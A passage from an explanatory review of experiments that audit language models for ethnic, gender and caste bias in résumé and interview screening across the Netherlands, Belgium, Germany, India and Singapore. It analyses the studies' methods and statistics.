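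The two signals can also point to bias in opposite directions. When a Dutch prompt stated the person's origin, GPT-3.5 was 0.9 points more likely to answer yes for a Moroccan than for a European-American. When the prompt used names instead, it was 2.4 points less likely to answer yes for the Moroccan applicant. These differences are small and some of the change may be chance, but an auditor who used only labels would have concluded that Moroccans had a slight advantage.

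This may be because a label states the group outright, while a name only suggests it. A label also draws more attention to the person's identity, and post-training may have taught the model to be careful when a prompt mentions ethnicity. Huijzer and Chen suggest that such training overcorrected, because stating that someone was African-American raised the chance of a "yes" in both models and both languages. In Dutch, GPT-4o favoured African-Americans over European-Americans by 3.7 points when the prompt stated their background, but by only 0.3 when it used names.

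The label and the name may not describe the same person. "A Moroccan person" could be a foreign citizen who needs a work permit, whereas someone named Yassine may well have been born in Rotterdam. Avinash is a Hindustani name, but many people from Suriname are not Hindustani. No first name reliably signals that someone is non-binary, so that group can only appear in the explicit prompts. Comparing Yasmina with Michael, two of Amsterdam's example names, changes the apparent origin as well as the gender.

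Varying names is closer to real screening than stating origin, because almost every application has a name and few applicants describe themselves as "a Moroccan person". Some application forms and CVs do state nationality or sex, though, so explicit information is somewhat realistic too. The most realistic test would vary the name on a complete CV and keep the nationality line the same, as an earlier experiment in Belgium did.

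### Complete CVs in Flanders

*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) reports one of the first European correspondence experiments on a language model, run in June 2023 on the 13 June version of GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded. Lippens took 1,920 vacancies in 23 occupations from the public employment service of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and paired each with one suitable CV. Each CV listed Belgian nationality and appeared under 18 names, a man's and a woman's from each of nine groups. The instructions, vacancies and CVs were in Dutch, and the model rated how likely it was to invite the candidate, from 1 to 100.

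Applicants with Dutch names scored 67.6 on average. Every other group scored lower:

| Names | Points below Dutch names |
|---|---|
| White American | 0.96 |
| Arab | 1.41 |
| Central African | 1.55 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 |
| Turkish | 1.75 |
| Black American | 1.84 |
| Asian | 2.16 |
| Eastern European | 2.42 |

All eight differences are statistically significant but small. Scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the average penalty is roughly 0.13 standard deviations. But the model gave two thirds of applicants a score of exactly 50 or 70, so the effect on who gets an interview depends heavily on the employer's cutoff. At a cutoff of 60, 74.9% of applicants with Dutch names would get an interview, compared with 69.2% of the others. At 75, the figures are 18.8% and 16.0%. The gap in percentage points is smaller at the higher cutoff, but the relative disadvantage is larger, as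 the other applicants' interview rate falls from 0.92 to 0.85 times that of applicants with Dutch names.

Lippens compares the ratios at a cutoff of 75, where the model's relative penalties were close to their largest, with recent field experiments on Belgian employers:

| Names | GPT-3.5 | Belgian employers |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern European | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Arab | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.86 | 0.85 |
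| Black | 0.84 (American), 0.86 (Central African) | 1.00 |

The model was less biased than employers against Eastern European and Arab applicants, about as biased against Turkish applicants, and more biased against Black applicants. As Lippens says, the human and model experiments used different names and comparison groups, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Men's and women's scores did not differ overall, but women scored lower in some male-dominated jobs (by 2.2 points for site managers) and higher in some other jobs (by 2.5 points for clothing sales). This resembles the pattern in the PNAS study of American occupations. Turkish women scored 1.17 points below Turkish men and 2.03 below Dutch men, according to the study's coefficients. Lippens gives the gap between Turkish women and Turkish men as 1.78 points, but that figure also includes the slight advantage of Dutch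 women over Dutch men.

Scores differed much more between individual names than between groups. Among Central African men, Tanguy Mangala scored 7 points higher than Gaetan Bihsinga. Lippens interprets such differences as a likely sign of bias against specific names, but warns that there may be too few repetitions to be sure. The warning deserves more weight than the finding, because chance alone could produce a gap this large. The experiment used 812 full names about 43 times each, with about 45 names for each combination of ethnicity and gender. Scores varied so much that the best and worst of 45 names would typically end up 8 or 9 points apart even if the model treated them all the same.

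The penalty for White American names is harder to interpret. Lippens attributes it at least partly to the prompt language, because these applicants belong to a majority group at home. This is consistent with results from the Japanese-adapted model Swallow, which treated Japanese names better in Japanese than in English. But Lippens didn't run the test in English, so it can't separate the effect of language from the effect of having an unusual name for an applicant to a Flemish job. Huijzer and Chen tested both languages and found no advantage for names that matched the prompt language. GPT-3.5 was less favourable to Dutch names than to European-American ones in both. GPT-4o preferred the Dutch names in English and the European-American names in Dutch, the opposite of what Lippens's explanation predicts.

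Lippens also argues that the bias comes from the text OpenAI first trained the model on, because changing the temperature didn't affect the bias. But temperature only affects the finished model, so we can't tell from this result whether the bias came from the first stage of training or from post-training.

### What a Dutch-adapted model can show

If bias comes from training text, a model trained on more Dutch text might behave more like a Dutch employer. This makes Geitje-7B-Ultra the most interesting of the four models in the Dutch benchmark. It is a conversational version of GEITje, which is Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model trained further on Dutch books, forums, Wikipedia and web pages.

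Comparing Geitje with GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku gives little evidence about the effect of that Dutch text, because the models also differ in size, original training data and post-training. EuroLLM-9B is closer in size, but another team built it from different data. The benchmark does show that local training hasn't made Geitje free of bias.

GEITje is best compared with Mistral, the model it came from. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) compared the two, though not on hiring. Its test gives a model pairs of sentences about a group, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model prefers the more stereotyped one. GEITje consistently scored as more biased than Mistral on this test. The study attributes this largely to the Dutch training data but calls that explanation speculative. One reason for caution is that a model that understands Dutch better may also recognise Dutch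 stereotypes better. The models' answers also changed when the researchers told them to play a "good" or a "bad" person, so the score partly measures how a model responds to a role.

The same comparison would be easy to make with the hiring benchmark, and it would guard against wrongly attributing a gap in Geitje's results to Dutch text. A later version of Mistral 7B has a 12-point gap by origin in Amsterdam's table, the second largest of all 27 models. If Geitje had a similar gap, it might have inherited it from Mistral.

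Where a model was developed doesn't explain Amsterdam's results either. EuroLLM and the Swiss model Apertus have gaps by origin of at most one point, while the four models from Mistral, also European, have gaps of 4 to 12 points.

### German résumés that reveal gender without a name

Many applicants now have a chatbot write their résumé, and the PNAS study found that the wording of such résumés can reveal gender even without a name. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested this in German, for origin as well as gender:

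1. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, containing skills and preferences but no name, age, gender or ethnicity.
2. They combined each profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Every applicant was 40, and the first names were common ones for people born in 1985. Each man shared a surname with a woman.
3. They had each model write a German résumé for all 1,200 combinations. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, all since superseded.
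4. They deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles. *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*.
5. They trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the original name had been a man's or a woman's, and did the same for German and Turkish names.

The classifier only sees how often each word occurs, with rarer words counting for more:

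weight of a word = times it appears in the résumé × (log(1,200 ÷ number of résumés containing it) + 1)

The weighting multiplies a word's count by 1 if the word appears in every résumé, and by about 3.3 if it appears in 120 of them. The classifier then keeps only the few words that help most. The researchers trained it on 80% of the profiles and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a particular person's skills. They repeated this with 30 different splits.

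They report accuracy and the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 0.5 on both.

| Model | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | German or Turkish: accuracy | German or Turkish: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
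| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The gender results are similar to those in the PNAS study, but the clues to gender are different. Leininger and colleagues found that the models did not consistently describe women as friendlier or more helpful. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a gendered equivalent, presumably *Fachmann*, and Gemini used *Profi*.

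Part of the leak therefore comes from how the researchers neutralised the text. They merged *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word, so the choice between the merged word and *Fachkraft* still revealed gender. Replacing all three with one word would remove the strongest clue in GPT-4o-mini's résumés. It might not be enough in general, because Gemini's use of *Profi* shows that word choices can differ between models.

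The near-chance results for Turkish names are encouraging, but they don't prove that nothing leaked. The method selects the simplest classifier that does about as well as the best one, and so can discard weak clues. A few résumés still contained markers of origin, such as Turkish listed as a mother tongue, which a human reader or a language model would recognize at once. The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, also leaked slightly more about origin (an AUC of 0.579).

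Leininger and colleagues didn't give the résumés to a screening model, so the effect on hiring is unknown. A screener could infer gender from the vocabulary and treat women differently. It could also score *Profi* higher than *Fachkraft* without inferring gender, which would still disadvantage women, or the two words might not affect its scores. To find out, researchers could have a model score the anonymised résumés and compare the scores of those written from the same profile for men and for women. They would need several résumés per name, because the generated text varies somewhat each time.

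The researchers suggest that applicants leave their name out when asking a chatbot for a résumé and add it afterwards. If the request contains no name or other sign of gender, the model has no basis for varying the résumé by gender. An employer can't do this for them, because the model has already chosen the wording by the time the résumé arrives.

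## India: interview answers, English style and caste names

An interview transcript contains far more of the applicant's own wording than a résumé does, and that wording can still affect a model's score after the name is removed. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two models score anonymised interviews with Indian and UK job seekers, then put different Indian names on the same interviews. Scores differed widely between the two countries, but the names had no reliable effect.

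### Anonymised interviews from two countries

The researchers recruited 100 Indian students at their own university and 100 people in the UK and Ireland through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were looking for work. The participants recorded video answers to five interview questions for an unspecified professional job, starting with an introduction and going on to topics such as work experience, leadership and career goals. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders such as "City Y". Technical problems reduced the set to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

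GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two 2024 models that have since been superseded, rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on a dozen statements, such as whether a recruiter would be willing to hire the person. The researchers instructed the models to act as a recruiter and not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. They then combined the ratings into four scores: hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling (whether the candidate told a clear and concise story).

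Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones. To test the difference, Rao and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every Indian transcript with every UK one. Its result, *U*, converts into a more intuitive number:

chance that an Indian transcript beats a UK one = *U* ÷ (99 × 95)

A tie counts as half a win, so 50% would mean no difference. The last column of the table shows the UK advantage that remained after the researchers controlled for style.

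| Score | Indian transcript wins, GPT-4o | Indian transcript wins, Gemini | UK advantage after controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% | 0.444 |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% | 0.490 |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% | 0.275 |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% | 0.826 |

Only Gemini's difference on self-promotion could easily be due to chance.

### Five measures of style

The researchers suspected that the models preferred a certain way of speaking. They fitted a regression, which estimates how much UK and Indian transcripts would still differ if they had the same values on five measures:

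- The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, but it also falls as an answer gets longer, because speakers repeat common words.
- Average sentence length is the number of words per sentence. In a transcript, this depends on where the speech-recognition software puts the full stops.
- Flesch Reading Ease combines sentence length with the number of syllables per word. A higher score means easier text.
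- The hedging ratio is the share of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps".
- The assertive ratio is the share of words such as "clearly" and "certainly".

With these controls, UK transcripts still scored 0.444 points higher on hireability. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.61. Country and style together explained only 23% of the variation in hireability. Rao and colleagues don't say whether they used GPT-4o's scores, Gemini's or an average for this analysis.

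They interpret the style results as a penalty for long sentences, which they say could disadvantage people used to formal Indian English. Their own numbers don't support this. The reading-ease formula already contains sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the regression, one extra word per sentence directly lowers the hireability score by 0.014 points. It also makes the text harder to read, which adds back about 0.016 points because harder text scored higher. The two effects roughly cancel out, as they do for the other three scores. The remaining effect is that longer words score higher, with an extra tenth of a syllable per word going with about 0.14 more points on hireability.

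The type-token ratio may be misleading too. Transcripts with a more varied vocabulary scored lower on self-promotion and storytelling, and the researchers suggest that the models give lower scores when there is too much variety. A simpler explanation is that the models gave higher scores to people who said more, since longer answers have lower ratios. The regression didn't include answer length, so if the UK participants talked for longer, that could also explain part of their advantage.

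### Is the gap bias?

The gap may reflect a bias towards Western ways of speaking, as Rao and colleagues suggest, but a fair model would produce the same gap if the UK participants gave better answers. No transcript appears under two identities, so this comparison can't show that identity changed anyone's score.

There are good reasons to think they might have. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older. Of the UK participants, 64 were also students, but at least 14 of those must have been 30 or older, because only 50 people in the group were under 30. Someone with ten years of work experience has more to say about leadership or a difficult colleague, and the largest gap was in storytelling. The UK participants also spoke English as their first language, whereas the Indian students reported professional fluency.

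The researchers acknowledge these differences but argue that the gap is still concerning because both groups were randomly selected job seekers. However, one group came from a single university and the other from volunteers on a website, so neither was a random sample in the usual sense.

Speech recognition could have added to the gap. Whisper can be less accurate with non-Western accents, and a few misheard words can make a sensible answer look confused. When the researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand, most of the errors were in names of people and places, which they had replaced anyway. Transcription therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but they don't report an error rate for each country. An employer who used the same software would reject people because of transcription errors even if the scoring model were fair.

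The researchers did not compare the models' scores with human ratings. If experienced recruiters had rated the same transcripts without knowing the country, the researchers could have checked whether the models scored Indian candidates lower than UK candidates whom the recruiters rated equally. Even this check would not be conclusive, because recruiters may have their own prejudices about Indian English. Using recruiters from both countries would help.

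An experiment could separate the quality of an answer from its style more directly. Researchers could take a strong and a weak answer to the same question and write each in Indian and British English, keeping its facts, structure and length the same. Readers from both countries would confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. If a model scored the Indian version lower, the gap between the two scores would measure the penalty for style. Researchers could then compare that penalty with the score gap between the strong and weak answers, which reflects a real difference in quality. A simpler first step would be to compare the Indian students only with UK students of the same age, using transcripts corrected by a person.

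### Eight identities on each transcript

The second experiment did hold the answers constant. Rao and colleagues made eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts, each with a different name, to cover every combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. (Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy still associated with large differences in pay.) They drew the names from a list of 60, with 5 to 10 for each combination, and had GPT-4o score all 400 versions.

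Caste and region had no statistically significant effect on any of the four scores. Gender had a small effect on hireability (p = 0.031) and positive impression (p = 0.034), but the researchers don't give its direction, and it disappeared in a follow-up test. It also would not be significant after the Bonferroni correction for twelve tests (three signals for each of four scores).

This result doesn't contradict the gap between India and the UK, because swapping names can't detect a penalty for the way people speak. A model could ignore caste names and still mark down the English of applicants who went to poorer schools, many of them from lower castes. The researchers also didn't test whether seeming Indian lowers a score, because all the names were Indian. They could have tested this by putting British names on the Indian transcripts and Indian names on the UK ones.

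### What a null result can rule out

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an effect is zero. It may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect it. Rao and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the names, but the size of the experiment gives a rough idea of what it could have found. Each transcript had four upper-caste and four lower-caste versions, which makes 200 pairs. By the usual rule of thumb, the smallest standardised within-pair difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is:

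smallest detectable d_z ≈ 2.8 ÷ √(number of pairs) = 2.8 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.2

The caste experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as GPT-4o's preference for women in the Japanese experiment (d_z = 0.383), but it could easily have missed one as small as DeepSeek-V3's (d_z = 0.153). If the differences between two versions of a transcript had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the caste experiment would probably have detected an average caste penalty of 0.1 points, but not one of 0.05.

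The null result therefore makes it very unlikely that caste names have an average effect close to the 0.444-point gap between the countries, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter at a strict cutoff. The real limit is probably somewhat higher than 0.2, because with so few names per group, one unusual name can distort the average. The analysis also looked at caste, region and gender separately, so it could have missed a penalty that applied only to a combination, such as lower-caste women from the South.

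Vohra and Ravikiran were more rigorous about their null results, although they didn't test caste names. Before running the analysis, they chose the smallest effect worth ruling out, which was 0.090 points on a five-point scale for ratings. They then found that the difference between Black and White names in hiring was below 0.084 points. They also planted artificial differences in a set of medical-triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. A planted difference of 0.50 places was estimated at 0.48, and one of 0.10 places was estimated at 0.08, but the smaller estimate couldn't be distinguished from zero. Rao and colleagues could run the same check by subtracting 0.1 points from every lower-caste score and repeating their analysis.

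More basically, it is unclear whether GPT-4o registered the names at all. Rao and colleagues didn't ask it to guess each candidate's caste, whereas Gaebler and colleagues did include such a check for race in the Texas experiment. The name was also a very small part of a long transcript, and the prompt had told the model not to speculate about identity.

### A shortlist that favoured dominant castes

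Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, found that caste surnames had a very large effect on the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. They used three groups based on Indian government categories. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are communities once treated as "untouchable", and many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are India's Indigenous peoples. The third group, "Others", contains everyone else. Zaveri and Shah call it dominant, though it includes the Other Backward Classes, a large official category of disadvantaged communities.

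The shortlisting experiment worked as follows:

1. They generated 48 résumés for an engineering job and compiled 90 first names and 270 surnames, 90 surnames from each group.
2. They drew 12 résumés at random and gave each a random name, so that every group had four candidates.
3. They asked the model to choose three of the 12 for "a role with open ended requirements".
4. They repeated this 1,000 times with new draws.

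Because the names were assigned at random, each group had equally good résumés on average. "Others" should have received a third of the places, but they got 84% with GPT-3.5 and 64% with GPT-4. Zaveri and Shah then tried to reduce this bias by first showing the model three résumés of previously hired people, one from each group. The table converts their results into the share of each group's candidates who were shortlisted.

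| Model and prompt | "Others" shortlisted | SC and ST shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 14% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 with past hires | 32% | 21% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 with past hires | 28% | 24% | 0.85 |

GPT-3.5's gap of 57 percentage points is far larger than any racial gap in the American experiments. The task probably explains part of the difference. The résumés were similar, there were no real job requirements, and 12 candidates competed for only three places, so the model had little besides the names on which to base its choices.

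A more serious concern is that the main text doesn't say how Zaveri and Shah ordered the 12 candidates' résumés. Position bias alone could have produced much of the gap if they always listed "Others" first, but not if they shuffled the list each time.

Their other experiments make it more plausible that the names themselves mattered. When they asked for 50 hypothetical people in a given occupation, SC surnames never exceeded 4% of the names in any of nine broad types of work, and ST surnames never exceeded 1%, though the two groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's workers. When they gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked it to invent a career, it assigned everyone with an ST surname a salary below 50,000 rupees a month, compared with about half of "Others". So GPT-3.5 associated these surnames with low-paid work, at least when it had no other information about the person.

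### No average effect in a larger audit

The November 2026 audit *Can AI Judge You?*, also from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, used newer models and a more structured task. It took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, covering IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. The researchers then made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and seven stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 résumés. Human experts agreed with the intended order of the versions in about 80% of their judgements.

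To test for caste bias, the researchers tried each résumé with 80 names, which combined men's and women's first names with either Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe (SC/ST) surnames or other surnames. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The scores had no statistically significant relationship with the surname group.

This null result is more informative than the one from the interviews in one respect, because the audit shows that the scores respond to qualifications. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average score in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in 13 for MiniMax. Yes-or-no answers were much less sensitive. Nemotron's shortlisting rate fell in only two of the 14 jobs, so a caste test based on its yes-or-no answers could have missed a sizeable effect. But the researchers don't report the average difference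 between the surname groups or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how small an effect they could have detected.

The researchers do give examples of the same résumé receiving very different scores under different names. For an IT job, GPT-OSS gave a weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, which they classed as SC/ST, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. DeepSeek gave a surgeon's résumé 30 points under Rahul Damor, also classed as SC/ST, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron did the opposite with a lawyer's résumé, giving 78 points to Sneha Yadav, a name they placed in the disadvantaged group, and 55 to Sneha Jha. These examples provide little evidence about caste, because 80 names make 3,160 possible pairs for every résumé and model, and anyone who looks for extreme cases will find some in both directions. They do show that a single score from these models can be quite unreliable.

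In the caste test, the researchers scored each résumé on its own so that order couldn't affect the results. They tested the effect of order separately by showing the models pairs of résumés of different quality in both orders. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, Nemotron 58% more often and DeepSeek 45%. When the researchers showed four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest did best when it came last. The models in Rozado's test and in Vohra and Ravikiran's mostly favoured the first candidate, so an employer can't assume that the same position always helps.

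Like the older models, these four rarely produced SC/ST surnames when asked to invent people for a job (8% to 11%, compared with 29% in the census data the researchers used). But the surnames had no detectable average effect when the models compared a résumé with clear requirements. A model's associations with a group therefore don't necessarily carry over into its hiring decisions.

The gap was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 and undetectable in the later models. This doesn't establish that newer models have overcome the problem, because the task also changed, from picking three out of 12 with no criteria to scoring one résumé against a job description. Running Zaveri and Shah's shortlist on the newer models, in random order, would show which change mattered.

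### Why names are a poor signal of caste

All three experiments depend on the models recognising caste from a name, which is harder than recognising race from an American name. The link between surname and caste varies by region and community. Many Indians have a surname such as Kumar that people of many castes share, and in much of South India people use their father's name or an initial instead of a caste surname.

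Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, measured how well models can infer caste from names alone. Gemini 3.0 Flash distinguished Scheduled Caste (SC) from Scheduled Tribe (ST) politicians with 99.2% accuracy among 131 members elected in 2024 to seats reserved for one group or the other. It did much worse with four categories: SC, ST, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. Its accuracy was 75.3% for landowners in Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, and 57.7% for village council heads in Rajasthan, where they often don't.

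The January version of Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) gives separate figures for Scheduled Caste (SC) names, which in Bihar include well-known caste surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh.

| Model | SC names recognised, Bihar | SC names recognised, Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.7% | 42.7% |
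| GLM-4.7 | 56.0% | 4.0% |

We would learn almost nothing about GLM-4.7 from a caste test with names from Rajasthan, because the model would hardly ever recognise a Scheduled Caste applicant. GPT-4o, the model in the interview experiment, correctly distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe politicians 91.5% of the time. This suggests that it can recognise many caste names, but choosing between two groups is much easier than placing a name in the whole caste hierarchy.

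Researchers face the same difficulty when they label the names. Zaveri and Shah used software that looks up each surname in census data covering about 140 million people in 19 states and assigns it to the most common category. A surname can belong mainly to one group in one state and to another elsewhere, so a national label is wrong for some applicants. Some labels in *Can AI Judge You?* also look doubtful. The audit defines its disadvantaged group as SC and ST, but Yadav and Nadar are mostly surnames of communities the government lists as Other Backward Classes. Mislabelled names make the two groups more alike and can hide a real difference between them.

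Using only the most recognisable surnames would give a stronger signal, but the results would apply only to people with those surnames. Researchers could choose names for a particular state, ask local people and the models to identify each name's caste, and report results separately for the names that the models recognise.

Other studies state the caste outright. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models rating marriage profiles generally favoured higher castes and added a further penalty for Dalits. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, on advice about salaries, pay rises and freelance prices. The prompts were in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and each stated one of 87 identities, 24 of them castes. When two prompts differed only in the identity, the recommended amounts differed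 by 20.2% on average.

The average covers six kinds of identity, so it isn't a measure of caste bias in hiring. For most models, the largest differences were between urban and rural users. The average also counts every difference as positive, so unstable answers raise it even if no group does consistently worse. Sarvam had the largest average difference, at 37.9%, but it and DeepSeek V3.2 were the least consistent about which groups got the higher amounts.

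Stating an applicant's caste ensures that the model has this information, but few private-sector résumés in India include it. Application forms for government jobs do include a field for the applicant's official category, because the law reserves some posts for disadvantaged groups.

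## Languages and hobbies left on anonymised résumés

The redacted résumés in the Japanese experiment contained no other sign of gender, and the clues left in the German ones came from a chatbot's choice of words. Real applicants often give much plainer clues, such as the languages they speak, the clubs they belonged to and where they volunteer. These clues are harder to deal with than names because some may also be good reasons to hire someone.

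*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models respond to such markers in Singapore, where 74.3% of people are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9.0% Indian. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Gemma 3 12B, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, three sizes of Qwen 3, and Mistral Small 3.2. All came out in 2025, and newer models have since superseded them.

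### Forty versions of the same applicant

The researchers built the applications in four steps:

1. They collected 100 job adverts from Singaporean job sites, five for each of 20 occupations ranging from civil engineer to waiter. They left out adverts that required a particular ethnicity or language.
2. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each job, with small weaknesses such as slightly too little experience. This left room for an addition to improve the candidate's chances as well as harm them.
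3. They wrote 40 versions of a section headed "Additional Information", listing languages, school or college activities, volunteering and hobbies. There were five versions each for Chinese, Malay, Indian and White men and women. (The study calls the White group "Caucasian".)
4. They added each version to each résumé and kept one neutral copy without the section. With 41 résumés per job, this made 4,100.

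One of the Malay men speaks English and Malay, practises the martial art silat, helps with crowd control at Friday prayers and follows mixed martial arts. One of the White women speaks English, Dutch and French and competes in dressage. The Indian versions all list Tamil, so the results apply to Tamil speakers more than to Indian Singaporeans in general.

In the direct-comparison setting, a model saw one of the 40 versions next to the neutral copy and chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie. A win earned one point and a tie half a point. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results:

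win rate = (points when listed first + points when listed second) ÷ 2

If the extra section made no difference, the average win rate would be 50%. Résumés for different ethnic groups were never compared directly with each other, so any comparison between the groups depends on how well each did against the neutral résumé.

The second setting imitates screening a larger pool. The model scored each of the 41 résumés separately, on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each group's résumés reached the highest score for that job. They argue that this rate should be 100%, since 41 equally qualified candidates should all tie. This measure is very strict, because a candidate who scores 84 when the best score is 85 counts as a miss, although many employers would interview both.

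### Recognising who the applicant is

The models Tan and colleagues tested were good at guessing ethnicity and gender from these sections. Their F1 scores were between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. An F1 score combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often its guesses are right, and a perfect score is 1. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore did about as well.

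With no extra section, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.130 for ethnicity. The language line alone raised this to about 0.97, and the other lines added little. The gender score depended on those other lines. It was 0.474 with languages only, then 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

The experiment didn't test whether deleting only the language line hides an applicant's ethnicity. The researchers always removed hobbies first and languages last, so the models never saw the other markers without the languages. Mentioning a mosque or a form of classical Indian dance would presumably reveal ethnicity too.

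The task also differed from screening because the prompt told the model to act as a "demography classifier" and make a best guess based on stereotypes. A model that can work out an applicant's ethnicity when asked might not do so while scoring a résumé.

### Chinese applicants did best, but had better activities

Résumés for all four ethnic groups beat the neutral résumé on average. The win rates in the table combine the published results for different types of job, weighted by the number of jobs. The last column counts the activities in the study's lists of markers that mention a position such as captain, president or section leader.

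| Group | Win rate against the neutral résumé | Activities with a leadership position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| White | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

When the researchers ranked the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender within each model, Chinese men came first on average in both the direct comparisons and the scoring test. Indian men and women did worst in direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in scoring. The difference between the best and worst of the eight averaged about 6.5 percentage points in each setting. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring test, but Malay and Indian women ranked above the men in their own ethnic groups in direct comparisons.

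Tan and colleagues interpret these differences as a response to demographic markers unrelated to the job, though they acknowledge that a robotics club might suggest a useful skill. A more basic difference between the lists is leadership. The Chinese applicants include the captain of a basketball team, the president of a chess club and a patrol leader in the Girl Guides. The Malay applicants belong to a sports team, a cultural society and an art club, but none has a leadership role. A recruiter who gave no thought to ethnicity might well prefer the captain.

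This could explain at least part of the ranking, and why the models mostly agreed on it. The researchers' main check doesn't rule it out. They found the same order of ethnic groups in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, but leadership looks good in all three kinds of occupation. A fairer test would give every group the same positions, so that the president of the Chinese cultural society competed with the president of the Malay one.

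The researchers also warn that asking models to explain their decisions may amplify bias, but the evidence is weak. When models had to write two or three sentences before answering, the gap between groups grew in nine models and shrank in nine in the direct comparisons. In the scoring test, it grew in ten and shrank in eight. The safer conclusion is that asking for an explanation doesn't reliably reduce bias.

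### Changing only the language line

A smaller experiment avoided the problem with the activities by removing them, along with volunteering and hobbies, so that the only difference from the neutral résumé was one line listing languages. The researchers dropped two of the 100 jobs because other markers had accidentally stayed in the files. For each of the remaining 98 jobs, every model compared 20 pairs of résumés, five for each ethnic group, in both orders, for a total of 3,920 comparisons per model.

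They ran this on four of the smaller models. The version with Mandarin had the highest average win rate in all of them:

| Model | Win rate with Mandarin |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | about 51% |

The gap between the most and least favoured languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. The differences among languages were statistically significant in every model, with p-values below one in 100 billion.

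Those p-values probably overstate the certainty. All the Indian versions have the same line, "English, Tamil", and nearly all the Chinese ones have "English, Mandarin", so many of the comparisons for a job repeat the same text. The evidence really comes from 98 jobs. This hardly matters for a 13-point gap, but Mistral's gap of less than one point is small enough to ignore in practice.

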